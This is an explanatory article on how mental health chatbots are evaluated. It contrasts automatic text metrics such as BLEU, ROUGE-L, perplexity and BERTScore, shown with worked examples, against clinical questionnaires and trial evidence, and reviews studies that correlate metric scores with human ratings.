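# Evaluating mental health chatbots: automatic text metrics and validated questionnaires

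## Two ways of judging a mental health chatbot

A mental health chatbot is a program that talks with people to support their mental health. Some lead users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment in which people learn to notice and test the thoughts that make them feel worse. Others offer company or a place to talk at any hour. Interest in these chatbots comes largely from the shortage of human care. According to figures cited in *An Integrative Survey on Mental Health Conversational Agents* (Cho, Rai and colleagues, 2023), about half of people with mental health conditions in high-income countries, and about three quarters in low- and middle-income countries, receive no treatment.

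A scripted chatbot follows rules and sends messages that its makers wrote in advance. A retrieval-based chatbot searches a store of ready-made replies for the one that best fits what the user typed. A generative chatbot composes a new reply with a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text which words are likely to follow others. Among early mental health chatbots, Cho, Rai and colleagues class Woebot as scripted and Wysa as retrieval-based. Chatbots built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, came later. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models in Mental Health Care*, date the first studies of these models in the field to September 2022.

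Computer scientists mostly judge mental health chatbots by scoring what they write, while clinical researchers mostly ask users how they are doing. Whether high scores for a chatbot's writing predict its users' recovery is an empirical question.

### From one message to a person's state

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he lost his job in March, hardly sleeps, and no longer sees the point of applying for work. The chatbot replies that this sounds exhausting and asks how his last application went.

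An evaluator can score that answer on its own. A common way is to measure how much wording it shares with a reference reply, which a human (ideally a counsellor) wrote to the same message. BLEU and ROUGE-L are formulas for doing this. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, so a lower figure means more predictable wording. All three are automatic text metrics, meaning that a formula produces the score and nobody has to read the text. But if the counsellor had written that many people lose sleep after a layoff and suggested getting up at a fixed time, the chatbot's question would share almost no words with the reference reply. It would score close to zero on BLEU and ROUGE-L, although a therapist might be content with either answer.

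*Towards Explainable and Safe Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (2023), a survey, notes that researchers turned to these metrics because evaluation by people is expensive. It also notes that the reference replies that chatbot replies are compared with are scarce, and that their quality is hard to guarantee.

The alternative is a dialogue-quality rating, in which a person, or a language model acting as a judge, scores the reply for qualities such as empathy. *CARE-MH* (2026), a project to make evaluations of mental health models comparable, includes a rating of this kind that covers 200 test cases per system and seven qualities, including active listening, safety, clarity and respect for boundaries.

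An evaluator can also score the whole conversation. Some twenty messages in, the man might mention that he has been giving his things away. Even if every reply so far has been kind and sensible, the chatbot could still fail to notice that he may now be in danger. *EMPATH* (2026), a safety benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, has 19 scores, each from 1 to 10, and several make sense only for a whole conversation. One covers reassessing risk as it changes from turn to turn, and another covers carrying earlier context forward.

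None of these scores shows whether the man is sleeping better a month later. To find out, clinical researchers would ask him using a validated questionnaire, a fixed set of questions whose scores have been shown to measure a mental state consistently. The PHQ-9 measures depression from 0 to 27 and the GAD-7 measures anxiety from 0 to 21, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms. If the man's PHQ-9 score fell from 16 to 11 in the six weeks after he started, his symptoms have eased. The two scores don't describe what the chatbot wrote or establish that it contributed to the change.

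### What it takes to show a benefit

People tend to look for help when they feel particularly bad, and many would feel somewhat better a few weeks later whatever they did. Showing that the chatbot caused any improvement therefore requires a control group of similar people who do not get the chatbot, or who get it only after the study ends (a waiting-list control). A randomised trial assigns participants to groups by chance, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck, and these differences tend to shrink as the number of participants grows.

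Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, written *d* or *g*, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual scores scatter around the average. If the chatbot group ends with an average PHQ-9 score of 11, the control group averages 13, and the standard deviation is 5, the effect size is 2 / 5 = 0.4 in the chatbot's favour. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare trials that used different questionnaires.

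Correlation can help show whether text scores can stand in for effects on users' mental health. It is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such relation. If researchers computed a BLEU score for each of thirty chatbots and ran a randomised trial of each, a strong correlation between the scores and the effect sizes would be a good reason to use BLEU as a surrogate measure. A surrogate is a quantity that researchers measure in place of the outcome that matters because it is cheaper or quicker. Thirty trials are a lot of work, so researchers are more likely to look for correlations between conversations and outcomes within a single study. These are harder to interpret, because a user who is already recovering may write longer and more hopeful messages and so get better replies.

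### Two literatures

Cho, Rai and colleagues compared the two research traditions by searching four computer science databases and PubMed, the main index of medical research, for papers published from 2017 to 2022. They ended up with 102 papers that built or tested a mental health chatbot, 59 from computer science and 43 from medicine. Of the computer science papers, 30 used some automatic evaluation. Of the medical papers, 40 measured human outcomes. Thirteen of the medical papers also used automatic evaluation, but for things like time spent in the app, not the quality of the chatbot's output. The ACL Anthology, the archive of the main conferences on computational linguistics, contributed only six papers, all of which looked at dialogue quality alone and did not discuss users' well-being as a clinical questionnaire would measure it.

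These counts are easy to over-interpret because both categories are broad. "Automatic evaluation" in the survey includes word counts, session lengths and the accuracy of emotion classifiers. The survey's appendix names BLEU for only three of the 30 papers, though it shortens long entries and may omit one or two more. "Human outcomes" also covers a mix of measures, including ratings of helpfulness and ease of use as well as changes in depression. The disciplines also overlap more than the headline figures suggest. In the appendix, at least a dozen of the 59 computer science papers are listed as using a questionnaire on depression, anxiety, distress or well-being. Most of those came from the ACM library, which is strong in human-computer interaction, and none came from the ACL Anthology. The disciplines do differ, but the gap is widest between medicine and language generation research.

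Part of the explanation is that the two traditions were, to a fair extent, evaluating different kinds of chatbot. None of the 43 medical papers used a generative one. When a psychologist has written every message in advance, comparing the messages with a psychologist's reference reply would only assess the psychologist's writing, and perplexity would be equally irrelevant. A generative system can produce replies nobody has seen before, so its developers need a way to check thousands of them, and automatic metrics were already available from research on machine translation and summarisation.

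Cho, Rai and colleagues recommend evaluating a chatbot's replies with automatic metrics and dialogue ratings, and its effect on users with mental health questionnaires. They also suggest that computer scientists add before-and-after measurements and seek ethics review, and that medical researchers try generative methods. This is reasonable advice, and a study that followed it would be better than most. But reporting a BLEU score and a change in PHQ-9 in the same paper does not show that the two are related, and if they conflict, a reader needs to know which to believe.

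### How far the division still holds

*Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 papers on mental health that appeared in the ACL Anthology over about five years, up to November 2025. Half relied only on standard computational linguistics metrics, such as accuracy, BLEU and ROUGE. According to the paper's table and a count of its appendix entries, 52% involved no human evaluation, though its text gives 54%. Of the papers that did include human evaluation, 29% used no mental health experts.

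Most of this is less damning for chatbots than it sounds, because the 135 papers cover every kind of mental health task. Many describe programs that try to detect depression or suicide risk in social media posts, and accuracy against known cases is a sensible thing to report for a detector. In the appendix, the papers that build conversational systems mostly fall in the other half, under what Arnaout and colleagues call psychologically grounded metrics, meaning criteria drawn from psychological theory, clinical research or expert input. In practice these are often ratings of the dialogue rather than measures of outcomes in users. The appendix also shows that the share of papers with no human evaluation fell from 60% (52 of 86) up to 2024 to 37% (18 of 49) in 2025.

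*Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks most closely at counselling chatbots (the two first authors named Cho are different people). It reviews 20 systems from studies published between January 2020 and May 2025. The text reports that 11 studies used scores based on word overlap or variety of wording, and that six used perplexity or similar measures of fluency. The table of metrics supports slightly lower numbers, with BLEU or ROUGE in nine studies and perplexity in five. People also assessed 18 of the 20 systems in some way, but the panels were small, with four of the studies relying on six experts or evaluators each.

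No study in the review reported a registered randomised trial. On questionnaires the review contradicts itself, stating in one place that no study used the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 in a standardised clinical setting, and in another that three studies used psychometrically grounded tools, with the PHQ-9 as the example. The table lists the PHQ-9 for none of the three:

- The developers of HealMe, a chatbot for reworking negative thoughts, had users fill in the PANAS, a questionnaire on current mood, before and after a session.
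- The study of a system called Mello used scales for emotional intelligence and empathy without any human evaluation, so the scores describe the chatbot.
- The third study checked text against the criteria in the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses.

Only one study in 20 compared how users felt before and after using the chatbot, and it measured mood, which can improve for an hour without any change in depression.

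The lack of trials among these 20 systems does not mean the whole field lacks them. Arnaout and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, on how far generative chatbots reduce mental health problems, so outcome studies exist. A review that compares model designs and training methods, as Cho, Wang and colleagues' does, will mostly collect papers by people who design and train models.

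Reviews can give almost opposite pictures of the field depending on which studies they select. Gong, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-based Conversational Agents for Mental Health*, reviewed 132 studies from a search that ended in June 2024. Of these, 126 used questionnaires or scales and only 33 involved automatic evaluation. But all 132 studies had human participants, so the review leaves out papers that only scored text. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After ChatGPT*, reviewed 146 technical papers on emotional-support systems from 2020 to May 2024. Their selection rules excluded studies of clinical effectiveness or user experience. Together, the reviews show two sizeable bodies of work from overlapping years, but neither shows what share of all mental health chatbots has good evidence of either kind.

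Studies that use questionnaires can also be weak. Of the 126 studies that Gong and colleagues counted, 87 had fewer than 100 participants. Some of the instruments measure how easy the chatbot is to use, or how close users feel to it. Only 70 papers (six of them reviews) used standardised scales, and among studies that specified how long people used the chatbot, two to four weeks was most common. Gong and colleagues judge from the literature that automatic scores are only weakly linked to users' well-being, but they did not calculate a correlation. They argue that automatic metrics capture emotional nuance poorly, that measuring the bond between user and chatbot still requires human readers, and that few studies had checked language-model judges against experts. These arguments are plausible and give grounds for doubting the metrics, but they don't show that chatbots with higher scores help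 people no more than chatbots with lower ones.

Developers can argue that not every new system needs a trial, and Arnaout and colleagues largely agree. In their scheme, an exploratory system needs technical checks, a system at the validation stage needs expert judgment and user studies, and a deployed system needs evidence on safety, fairness and long-term effects. They sorted a random sample of 60 of their papers and found that 68% were exploratory, 32% were at the validation stage and none were at the deployment stage. On this view, a BLEU score is acceptable in a first paper as long as nobody presents it as evidence that the chatbot helps.

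I think the weak point in this defence is that early checks also decide which systems are developed further. A team that keeps only the version with the best overlap score is using that score as a surrogate for benefit, whatever it claims in its paper. If a discarded version would have helped users as much or more, the team won't find out.

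## What BLEU, ROUGE-L and perplexity calculate

Researchers devised BLEU for machine translation, ROUGE-L for automatic summarisation, and perplexity for speech recognition, where it measures how well a language model predicts the next word. Developers now also use all three to evaluate counselling chatbots. Raghavaraju, Giunti and Rieck (2026), in *Comparing Chatbot Performance Enhanced with Persistent Homology*, trained a range of small chatbots on four public collections of mental health dialogue and scored them with these metrics, among other measures. They justify using BLEU and ROUGE-L by arguing that replying to a user's message is similar to translation.

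The analogy between translation and chatbot replies is loose. Two competent translators of the same sentence will usually choose many of the same words, because the original determines what they have to express. But two good replies to a man who has lost his job could have almost no wording in common.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a former partner attacked her and asks whether she brought it on herself. The counsellor's reference reply is "you are not to blame for what happened". One chatbot gives the opposite answer, "you are to blame for what happened" (Reply A). Another gives an answer with the same meaning as the counsellor's, "none of this was your fault" (Reply B).

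### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002. The name is short for "bilingual evaluation understudy" because the formula was meant to stand in for human evaluations of translations, which could take months.

The calculation starts from n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. "To blame for" is a 3-gram. For each *n* from 1 to 4, the precision pₙ is the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

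pₙ = matching n-grams in the reply / all n-grams in the reply

Each n-gram in the reference can match only once. If the reference contains "you" once, the reply "you you you you" has a p₁ of 1/4. Without this rule, its p₁ would be 1, since every word in the reply occurs in the reference.

Precision alone would still favour very short replies, because the single word "you" also has a p₁ of 1. Papineni and colleagues therefore added a brevity penalty, BP. It depends on *c*, the number of words in the reply, and *r*, the number of words in the reference. If *c* is greater than *r*, BP is 1. Otherwise

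BP = e^(1 − r/c)

where e is about 2.718. The usual version of the metric, BLEU-4, multiplies this penalty by the geometric mean of the four precisions:

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The result lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. For Reply A the counts are as follows.

| *n* | n-grams in Reply A | Also in the reference | Precision | Missing from the reference |
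|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7/7 | none |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 5/6 | "are to" |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3/5 | "you are to", "are to blame" |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2/4 | "you are to blame", "are to blame for" |

The product of the four precisions is 0.25, and its fourth root is 0.707. Reply A has 7 words and the reference has 8, so the brevity penalty is e^(−1/7), or 0.867. BLEU-4 is 0.707 × 0.867, about 0.61.

Reply B has no words in common with the reference ("your" and "you" count as different words), so all its precisions and its BLEU score are 0. The reply that blames the woman scores 0.61.

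Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU for whole test sets, not single sentences. The standard calculation adds up the matches over all replies before it divides. A chatbot that gave Reply A to one user and Reply B to another, with this same reference for both, would score about 0.31, and the score would not show which user got which reply.

Short replies scored one at a time often get a BLEU-4 of 0 because they share no 4-gram with the reference. "What happened was not your fault" scores 0, although it has three words in common with the counsellor's answer, two of them adjacent. Researchers avoid this by smoothing, for example by adding 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction for *n* above 1. With that change, the reply scores 0.22, Reply A rises from 0.61 to 0.66, and Reply B stays at 0. Two teams that smooth differently can therefore publish different BLEU scores for identical replies.

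Reply B's zero is extreme, but good replies can score close to zero. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) gives three examples of good dialogue replies with BLEU scores of 0.05 to 0.07. One contains "to cook fish?" where the reference has "fish to cook?".

BLEU partly addresses this by allowing several references for each text and counting an n-gram if it occurs in any of them. If a second counsellor had written "none of this was your fault", Reply B would score 1. Reply A would also rise, to 0.71, because its brevity penalty would disappear. When two references are equally close to the reply in length, BLEU usually calculates the penalty from the shorter one.

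The number of references can affect BLEU scores considerably. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) tested the same type of model on Twitter conversations, with several references per message, and on film dialogue, with one. The standard version of the model scored 4.31 out of 100 on Twitter and 1.28 on the films, and they attribute the gap mainly to the number of references. In counselling, no practical number of references would cover every decent answer to the woman's question.

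### ROUGE-L

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, in 2004. Lin wrote in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation of the summaries at one large research competition would have taken more than 3,000 hours. BLEU's precisions measure how much of the candidate text occurs in the reference, while most uses of ROUGE emphasise recall, which is how much of the reference occurs in the candidate. Recall suits summaries because leaving out the main point is a serious fault.

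ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, LCS, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. The words need not be adjacent. If the reference has *m* words and the reply has *n* words, then

R = LCS / m

P = LCS / n

F = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

R is recall, P is precision, and β sets how much weight recall gets. When β = 1, recall and precision count equally, and the result is the F1 score.

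All seven words of Reply A occur in the reference in the same order, so the longest common subsequence (LCS) is 7. Recall is 7/8, precision is 7/7, and F1 is 2 × 0.875 × 1 / 1.875, about 0.93. For Reply B, the LCS is 0, so F1 is also 0.

Reply A scores higher on ROUGE-L than on BLEU because ROUGE-L penalizes gaps less. Without "not", five of Reply A's longer n-grams don't match the reference, and each mismatch lowers BLEU. The same omission shortens the longest common subsequence, which ROUGE-L uses, by one word out of eight.

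Lin's own example for ROUGE-L also involves a reversal of meaning. The reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, and "the gunman kill police" still scores 0.5, although it says the gunman did the killing. Lin rightly presents the difference between the two scores as an advantage over a metric that counts only pairs of adjacent words, which would score both candidates the same.

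In the summarisation competition, Lin set β so high that only recall counted. Summaries there had a target length, such as 100 words, which limited how much a system could gain by writing more. Chatbot replies have no such limit, so recall alone would favour long ones, which are more likely to contain the reference's common words in the right order. F1 is therefore the safer choice, though the choice makes little difference for Reply A, where recall alone gives 0.875.

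Word error rate, a similar metric used in speech recognition, has the same weakness. It is (S + I + D) / N, where S, I and D are the numbers of word substitutions, insertions and deletions needed to turn the computer's transcript into the correct one, and N is the number of words in the correct one. If Reply A were a transcript of the counsellor's sentence, its error rate would be 1/8, or 12.5%. Wahde and Virgolin (2022), in *Conversational Agents*, point out that leaving out "not" may completely change what a sentence means, while other words can be left out without any loss. They still consider the rate useful for comparing speech recognisers.

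### Perplexity

Perplexity involves no matching of words. A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity summarises the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If there are N of them, with probabilities q₁ to q_N, then

perplexity = (1 / (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_N))^(1/N)

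If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the product of those probabilities is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. The perplexity would be 1 if the model had given every token a probability of 1, and infinite if it had given any of them a probability of 0.

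Perplexity depends on both the model and the text, and papers on chatbots combine the two in different ways. Some developers calculate how well the chatbot's model predicts human-written replies that it was not trained on. The chatbot doesn't write anything during this test. Raghavaraju and colleagues describe using perplexity this way, to test how well a model has learned the language of clinical dialogue. Other developers have the chatbot write replies, run them through a separate language model, and treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency. To interpret a reported perplexity, a reader needs to know which calculation produced it.

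Perplexity favours stock phrases when it is used on generated replies. Li and colleagues trained a model on 20 million pairs of film lines. For the question "How old are you?", the model's most probable answer was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 per token. "Twenty-five" averaged −1.64. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.2 and 5.2, so "I don't know" scores much better even though it doesn't answer the question. The model also wrote stock phrases often. When it was tested on film scripts, four sentences, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its replies.

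"A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models" does not report perplexity, because its method steers the model away from its most probable answers by subtracting points from replies that would be likely whatever the other person had said. In a counselling chatbot, "I'm sorry to hear that" is the obvious example of such a reply. The sentence is fine in itself, but a chatbot that can say little else can still get a low perplexity, which counts as a good score.

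Perplexities from different models are often not comparable. The lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* warn against comparing them directly unless the models have the same vocabulary, or set of tokens. Perplexity depends on the number of tokens in a sentence as well as the sentence's total probability. If three models each give a sentence a total probability of 1/64 but split it into three, four and six tokens respectively, their perplexities are 4, 2.83 and 2.

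Raghavaraju and colleagues measured perplexity on a collection of counselling questions and answers and got 22.83 for distilgpt2, 14.40 for gpt2-medium and 8.39 for TinyLlama. The first two models use the same vocabulary, so gpt2-medium's lower perplexity means it predicts the counsellors' answers better. TinyLlama uses a different vocabulary, so part of its lead could come from the way it splits up words.

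Raghavaraju and colleagues mainly compared two versions of the same model, which avoids this problem. For one version, they added a string of numbers to each user's message to summarise the geometry of its wording. With this addition, distilgpt2's perplexity fell from 22.83 to 9.18. The strings follow a fixed format and are easy to predict, so the comparison is fair only if the perplexity calculation excludes them. The researchers excluded the user's side of the dialogue when they trained the models.

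### Distinct-n and BERTScore

Li and colleagues reported a measure of variety, distinct-n, instead of perplexity. Distinct-1 is the number of different words in all of a system's replies divided by the total number of words. Distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs divided by the same total. If a chatbot answers 100 messages with "I'm sorry to hear that", it produces 500 words, of which 5 are different, so its distinct-1 is 0.01. If it answers only ten messages that way, its distinct-1 is 0.1. Because distinct-n falls as the amount of text grows, a fair comparison between systems requires similar amounts of text.

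Distinct-1 is useful for detecting stock phrases that perplexity misses. On the Twitter data, Li and colleagues' method raised distinct-1 from 0.023 to 0.051. But more variety is not always better. An older system built on translation software reached 0.098, yet human judges preferred the replies from Li and colleagues' method.

Distinct-n is little help in judging the replies to the woman in the example. Neither Reply A nor Reply B repeats a word, so each scores 1 on its own. Reply B no longer scores lower for its choice of words, but only because the calculation ignores meaning, so six different words picked at random from a dictionary would also score 1.

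BERTScore compares meaning more directly. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the need for this with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference. BERTScore instead uses BERT, a language model that turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Words that people use in similar ways tend to get similar vectors. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

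For each word in the reference, BERTScore takes the most similar word in the reply, and the average of these similarities is the recall. For each word in the reply it takes the most similar word in the reference, and that average is the precision. If x₁ to xₘ are the vectors of the reference and y₁ to yₙ those of the reply, then

R = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

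This largely corrects Reply B's unfairly low score. "Fault" is close to "blame" and "your" is close to "you", so the reply gets credit for a paraphrase that BLEU and ROUGE-L miss.

Matching words by similarity still gives Reply A a high score. All seven of its words appear in the reference, and the only reference word it lacks is "not". Suppose, for illustration, that the seven pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and the closest match for "not" has a similarity of 0.6. Recall is then 0.91, precision is 0.95 and F is 0.93. Reply B, which shares no words with the reference, would need an average similarity above 0.93 to score higher.

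The metric's option to give more weight to rare words can make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues included it on the grounds that rare words are better indicators of what a sentence is about. A word's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of references that contain it. If half of the references in a counselling test set contain "not" and one in a hundred contains "blame", then "blame" counts more than six times as much as "not", and the missing "not" lowers Reply A's score even less.

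Tests on other kinds of text give similar results. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), which examined translations of emotional text, reports an average BERTScore of 0.85 for sentences with one serious error in sentiment, such as a word replaced by its opposite. That figure is hard to judge on its own because, as Zhang and colleagues note, raw BERTScores occupy a narrow part of the scale. They offer a correction that sets the average score for randomly paired sentences to 0.

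Comparing types of error is more informative. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews several such comparisons. In one, researchers damaged sentences step by step, and the scores of BERT-based metrics stayed relatively high when the change was a negation but fell for other kinds of damage.

Anschütz and colleagues also built NegBLEURT, a metric meant to be more sensitive to negation. They started from BLEURT, a metric based on a BERT model further trained on people's ratings of translations. They assembled 68,780 sentence pairs, half negations and half paraphrases, and trained a small version of BLEURT on most of them, together with some of the translation ratings. NegBLEURT was much more sensitive to negation than the original and handled dropped or repeated words about as well.

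A metric like this might well put Reply B ahead of Reply A. But a chatbot can blame someone without any negation for the metric to detect, for instance by asking "what did you expect?". NegBLEURT and BERTScore also depend on a reference. If a chatbot asked the woman whether she was safe tonight, its reply would share little wording or meaning with the counsellor's sentence, but it might be the best answer.

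### Proper uses

The scores are most useful to developers for tracking a model during training. A model trained for too long on a small collection of dialogues starts to memorise them. Its perplexity on those dialogues keeps falling, but its perplexity on dialogues outside the training set starts to rise, and that is a sensible point to stop. Raghavaraju and colleagues used BLEU on held-out dialogues for the same purpose with two of their older types of model. For BART, a larger model that already had general training in English, they used BERTScore.

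Automatic metrics can also reveal a broken model. When Raghavaraju and colleagues added their geometric features to BART, its BLEU score fell from 0.45 to 0.04 on one collection, and it fell on the other three as well. A drop that large is enough to conclude that something went wrong, even without a theory of counselling. A sudden drop in distinct-1 can likewise show that a chatbot has begun to give everyone the same answer.

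Overlap is the right measure when the exact wording matters. If a service wants its chatbot to give an approved emergency message and the correct telephone number, any departure from the reference may be a fault, although checking for an exact match would be simpler. Developers can also use overlap to check a software update that should not affect the chatbot's replies, with the old version's replies as the references. If random word selection is switched off, a BLEU score below 1 means that the replies have changed.

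In all these uses, the developer compares like with like and then looks for the cause. Using the score to rank chatbots by how well they would support someone treats it as a surrogate for benefit. In *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models*, a survey of AI in psychology, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate an old principle of psychological testing, that researchers must validate a measure against what it targets and not merely against a proxy. Lin checked ROUGE against people's scores for how much of a human summary's content a machine summary covered. That supports using ROUGE on summaries, but it is little evidence that ROUGE can measure the quality of replies to someone in distress.

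Raghavaraju and colleagues also report that, with the added features, the BLEU score of one of their older models rose from 0.40 to 0.42 on one collection and fell from 0.11 to 0.03 on another. The fall deserves investigation. The rise could come from better answers or from answers that resemble Reply A, and the developers would have to read the answers to find out.

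## Studies that compare automatic scores with people's judgments

To find out whether an automatic metric agrees with people's judgments, researchers collect replies from several chatbots to the same messages and calculate the metric for each reply. Raters who don't see those scores judge the same replies, often on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculate the correlation between the metric's scores and the ratings.

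Most studies use Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the automatic scores and human ratings follow a straight line, or Spearman's, which compares only how the two rank the replies. Researchers can correlate scores for single replies or average scores for whole chatbots. Averages usually give higher correlations because the quirks of single replies cancel out, but a study of five chatbots then has only five data points. Agreement among the raters also matters, since no metric can predict ratings that are mostly noise.

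### Everyday conversation

The best-known study of this kind, *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), used 20 Twitter conversations and 20 technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation came with five replies: one written by a person, one picked at random from elsewhere in the data, and three from chatbot models. Volunteers from the researchers' computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The table gives Spearman correlations between the automatic scores and these ratings.

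| | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 (single words and pairs) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of averaged word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the metrics had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings on Ubuntu. The study used only 100 replies per collection, so its estimates are rough. For a measured correlation of 0.36, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.5, and a true value of 0.3 is possible even for BLEU-4 on Ubuntu. The metrics clearly matched the ratings far less well than a second group of people did, but the sample is too small to show that they were useless.

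BLEU-4's correlation with people's ratings on Twitter is also less impressive than it looks. Only four replies scored above one billionth, because hardly any shared a run of four words with the reference. Nearly all of the correlation came from smoothing, which gave the other replies a tiny amount of credit for shared words and word pairs. Replies at least six words longer or shorter than the reference also had a lower average BLEU-1 than the rest (0.10 against 0.17), although people rated the two groups about the same (2.57 and 2.66).

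One of the Twitter examples could have come from a counselling chatbot. A user writes that she has never felt more sad and asks whether her friend really wants to hear the long story. In the reference reply, the friend says they have all day to listen. A model replied "i 'm just so happy for you". The metrics based on word vectors scored this reply highly, but people did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that it scored highly because "i" is a frequent word and "happy" is close in meaning to "welcome".

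Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, tested 23 metrics on ten collections of rated dialogue. The collection closest to counselling has 300 replies to people describing emotional experiences. The Pearson correlations with its ratings were −0.05 for BLEU-4, 0.03 for ROUGE-L and 0.05 for BERTScore. The best metric, DEB, reached 0.36. DEB needs no reference reply because its developers trained a language model to tell suitable replies from unsuitable ones.

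Word overlap did better on some collections of replies from older and weaker models, with ROUGE-L reaching 0.33 on a large set of Twitter dialogues. Yeh and colleagues suggest that overlap can pick out poor replies made up of irrelevant words but can't rank replies that are all reasonable. If so, the metrics have become less useful as chatbots have improved, since few current systems give such irrelevant replies.

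The newer metrics had a similar problem. GRADE, which also uses a trained language model, had a correlation of 0.60 with people's ratings of replies from an old type of model, but only 0.13 on a collection featuring Meena and Mitsuku, two much stronger chatbots. *DRE* (2025) compared metrics on three collections of general conversation. Correlations with people's ratings were below 0.4 for word overlap and above 0.6 for most scores from large language models.

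Correlations between whole chatbots need care when few chatbots are compared. In the same emotional collection where BLEU-4 had no relation to the ratings of single replies, its correlation with the ratings of whole chatbots was 1.00. The replies came from only two chatbots, and a straight line always passes through two points, so the correlation could only be 1 or −1. METEOR, an overlap metric that also counts synonyms, had a correlation of −1.00 on another collection with two chatbots.

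Neither comparison tested perplexity. Liu and colleagues left it out because researchers don't calculate it for single replies and can't calculate it for retrieval-based chatbots. Yeh and colleagues left it out because they didn't have access to the models that wrote the replies.

Word overlap can agree well with people's judgments when the question largely determines the answer. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a test of factual questions about local knowledge, BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated above 0.85 with people's judgments of correctness across whole systems on text questions. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German, BLEU correlated at 0.70 with human grades for 45 solutions. Some agreement was likely, because the graders' criteria were based on the same model solution that BLEU used as its reference. A counsellor's reply to a grieving person is a much looser standard for comparison than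 a model solution in law.

### Counselling and emotional support

Studies of counselling rarely report correlations between word-overlap scores and people's ratings. The closest example is *FEEL* (2024), which proposes a way of scoring emotional support with large language models. Its researchers collected replies on ten topics from three older dialogue systems and four large language models, keeping the lengths within a set range. They then compared each metric's ranking of the models with people's ranking.

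All the word-overlap metrics had negative Spearman correlations with people's judgments, from −0.03 for METEOR to −0.33 for ROUGE-2, with ROUGE-L at −0.20. The researchers' proposed score reached 0.40. The test covered only seven models and ten topics, and the researchers had an interest in the old metrics doing badly, so these results are not enough to conclude that overlap is actively misleading. A negative correlation is still plausible, because older systems trained on emotional-support dialogues may have picked up the wording of the references, while people may have preferred the large language models' replies.

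Correlations between experts' scores and LLM judges' scores are easier to find. They range from about 0.6 overall in *Beyond Empathy* (2025) to almost zero for empathy in *StoryMI* (2026).

Other studies report both automatic scores and human ratings but don't correlate them. Adhikary, Rawat and Chakraborty (2026), in *coTherapist*, built an assistant that answers therapists' questions about treatment. They tested seven versions on 100 questions with reference answers prepared by a licensed clinical psychologist. Five licensed psychologists and fifteen psychology students then rated answers from the final version and its predecessor, without knowing which was which. Both versions look up passages in therapy manuals, but the final one also plans, drafts and criticises its answer before replying.

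| | Predecessor | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (0 to 100) | 19.8 | 21.0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| BERTScore | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| Accuracy, rated 1 to 5 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Comprehensiveness, rated 1 to 5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Safety and trustworthiness, rated 1 to 5 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

The predecessor scored higher than the final version on ROUGE-L. The final version scored only slightly higher on BLEU and BERTScore, although the raters thought it was far better. Adhikary and colleagues describe the ratings as consistent with the automatic metrics, but this is true only of the direction of the difference, and only for five of the six metrics they used.

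Two versions are too few for a meaningful correlation, and the raters also judged answers to questions outside the test set. Ratings of the original model, before any of the added training, would have helped. BLEU rose by 4.0 points from that model to the predecessor, compared with 1.2 for the final step. If raters had seen only a small improvement over the larger step, that would have been strong evidence that BLEU measures the wrong thing, while a large improvement would have made BLEU look better than it does now.

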